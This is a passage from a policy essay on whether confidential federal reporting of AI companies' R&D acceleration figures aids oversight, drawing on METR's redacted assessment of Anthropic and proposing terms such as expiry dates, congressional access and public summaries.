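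Whether the promise is worth making depends on what the company would do without it. Let q be the chance that the company would disclose a piece of information openly, Q the chance that it would report it in confidence, and r the share of the information's value to oversight that remains after the control is applied. The promise helps if Q × r > q. If Q is 90% and r is 50%, the promise helps only if q is below 45%.

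For headline measurements, that chance has so far been high, at least at Anthropic. The company has published the 26% and three other figures without needing a promise from any federal office. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of its AI research. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work.

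The argument is much stronger for the evidence behind the measures. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw a large amount of Anthropic's internal data before publishing its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

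Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that fully explaining what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers accelerate too, increasing the dangers that concern METR. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the company that benefits from the secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

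A company's public statements can also differ from what it tells a confidential reader. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.4.

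So confidentiality does seem to provide detailed evidence and a check on the published version, but the confidential reader doesn't necessarily have to be a federal office. If Congress made reporting compulsory, companies could no longer threaten to stop reporting. They could still write vague reports. A promise of secrecy might improve those a little, though an audit would probably help more.

### Scrutiny that bypasses the federal office

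METR's study took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That estimate comes from interviews and informal polls, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to rely on it.

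METR could also publicly disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

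Others then used these conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, but the conclusions still gave thezvi enough to argue about how soon AI might improve itself without human help. If METR had done the work for a federal office under a CUI contract, it would have needed the office's permission to publish any of it.

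Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. McCandlish described METR's study as separate from that plan. Embedded evaluators could follow the index month by month and notice if the company changed how it rated the work. But their access would depend on Anthropic, which could end the arrangement or redact more heavily, and a company with worse figures might never start one.

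State law can remove some of that choice. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and an auditor who works from the company's own records doesn't need the federal copy, so a FEDCON marking wouldn't prevent the audit. How much this helps depends on what the auditor may publish and on the scope of the audit, which could cover whether a company follows its safety procedures but not how fast its research is accelerating.

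Neither route replaces everything a federal office could do. An office that received the same measurements from every large developer could compare them, which an evaluator inside one company can't do. This ability to compare is the best reason to have an office collect the 41%, and why the terms of access to the office's copy matter.

### Terms that would make the claim hold

An intermediate control could leave room for outside scrutiny if Congress or the office attached five terms to it.

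The report should carry no dissemination limit unless an official gives a written reason for limiting a particular passage. The Pentagon's Ukraine-aid papers show the problem with letting staff choose limits out of habit. Without a default limit, more people would read the report, so more of it would leak. A company may also disclose less if a state regulator can read the report and use it in an enforcement case. The office could keep methods in a separate appendix with its own short list of readers.

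**Named access for Congress and auditors.** Officials have contradicted one another for years about whether FEDCON excludes Congress. A statute that gave access by name to the relevant committees, GAO and the office's inspector general would settle the question, and it should also let them consult outside specialists. Some committee will eventually leak a figure or read one out to embarrass a company. Disclosing a percentage this way is tolerable, but disclosing a training method isn't, so specialists should read methods at the company or the office instead of receiving copies.

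Restrictions on these measures should have an expiry date. CUI needs one only "where feasible", which is too loose for figures that change this quickly. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a figure that stays restricted for two years will be useless to anyone deciding what to do. Six months seems long enough to restrict a percentage. The figure should then be published, since lifting a CUI control doesn't publish anything. Rivals could use the old figures to estimate the current one, which is a real but small drawback. Methods would need a longer period, and officials should be able to renew it if they explain why.

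Without a **public summary**, a committee can know that research is accelerating but be unable to show voters the evidence. The Pentagon's testing reports suggest that the law should also specify the summary's contents, which may otherwise be minimal. A summary of the 41% report would need to include the headline figure, the definition of "leads", any change in how the company rated the work, and the range of uncertainty. Someone who has read the full report should confirm that the summary represents it fairly.

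The summary should also state whether the withheld evidence affected the conclusions, as METR already does. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In the October assessment, it said the opposite. Readers can therefore trust the two reports to different degrees without seeing what the companies removed.

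The security risk is that rivals may learn who is ahead. Publishing only an average gives limited protection. If three companies average 30%, and two of them have published 26% and 40%, anyone can work out that the third is at 24%. A company that wants to hide a low figure from investors, or a high one from regulators, would have some reason to distort its report.

The Code of Federal Regulations already forbids agencies to mark information as CUI to conceal negligence or embarrassment, but an outsider who suspects this has no good way to enforce the rule. Anyone who reads the public summary should be able to challenge what it leaves out, and a body outside the office should decide within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. The backlog at the classification appeals panel suggests that missing the deadline needs to have a consequence. Restrictions on measurements could lapse if the body misses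 it, but restrictions on methods should stay in place, because releasing a method does more harm than deciding late. Companies would have to spend time defending their redactions, and some would respond by giving the office less detail.
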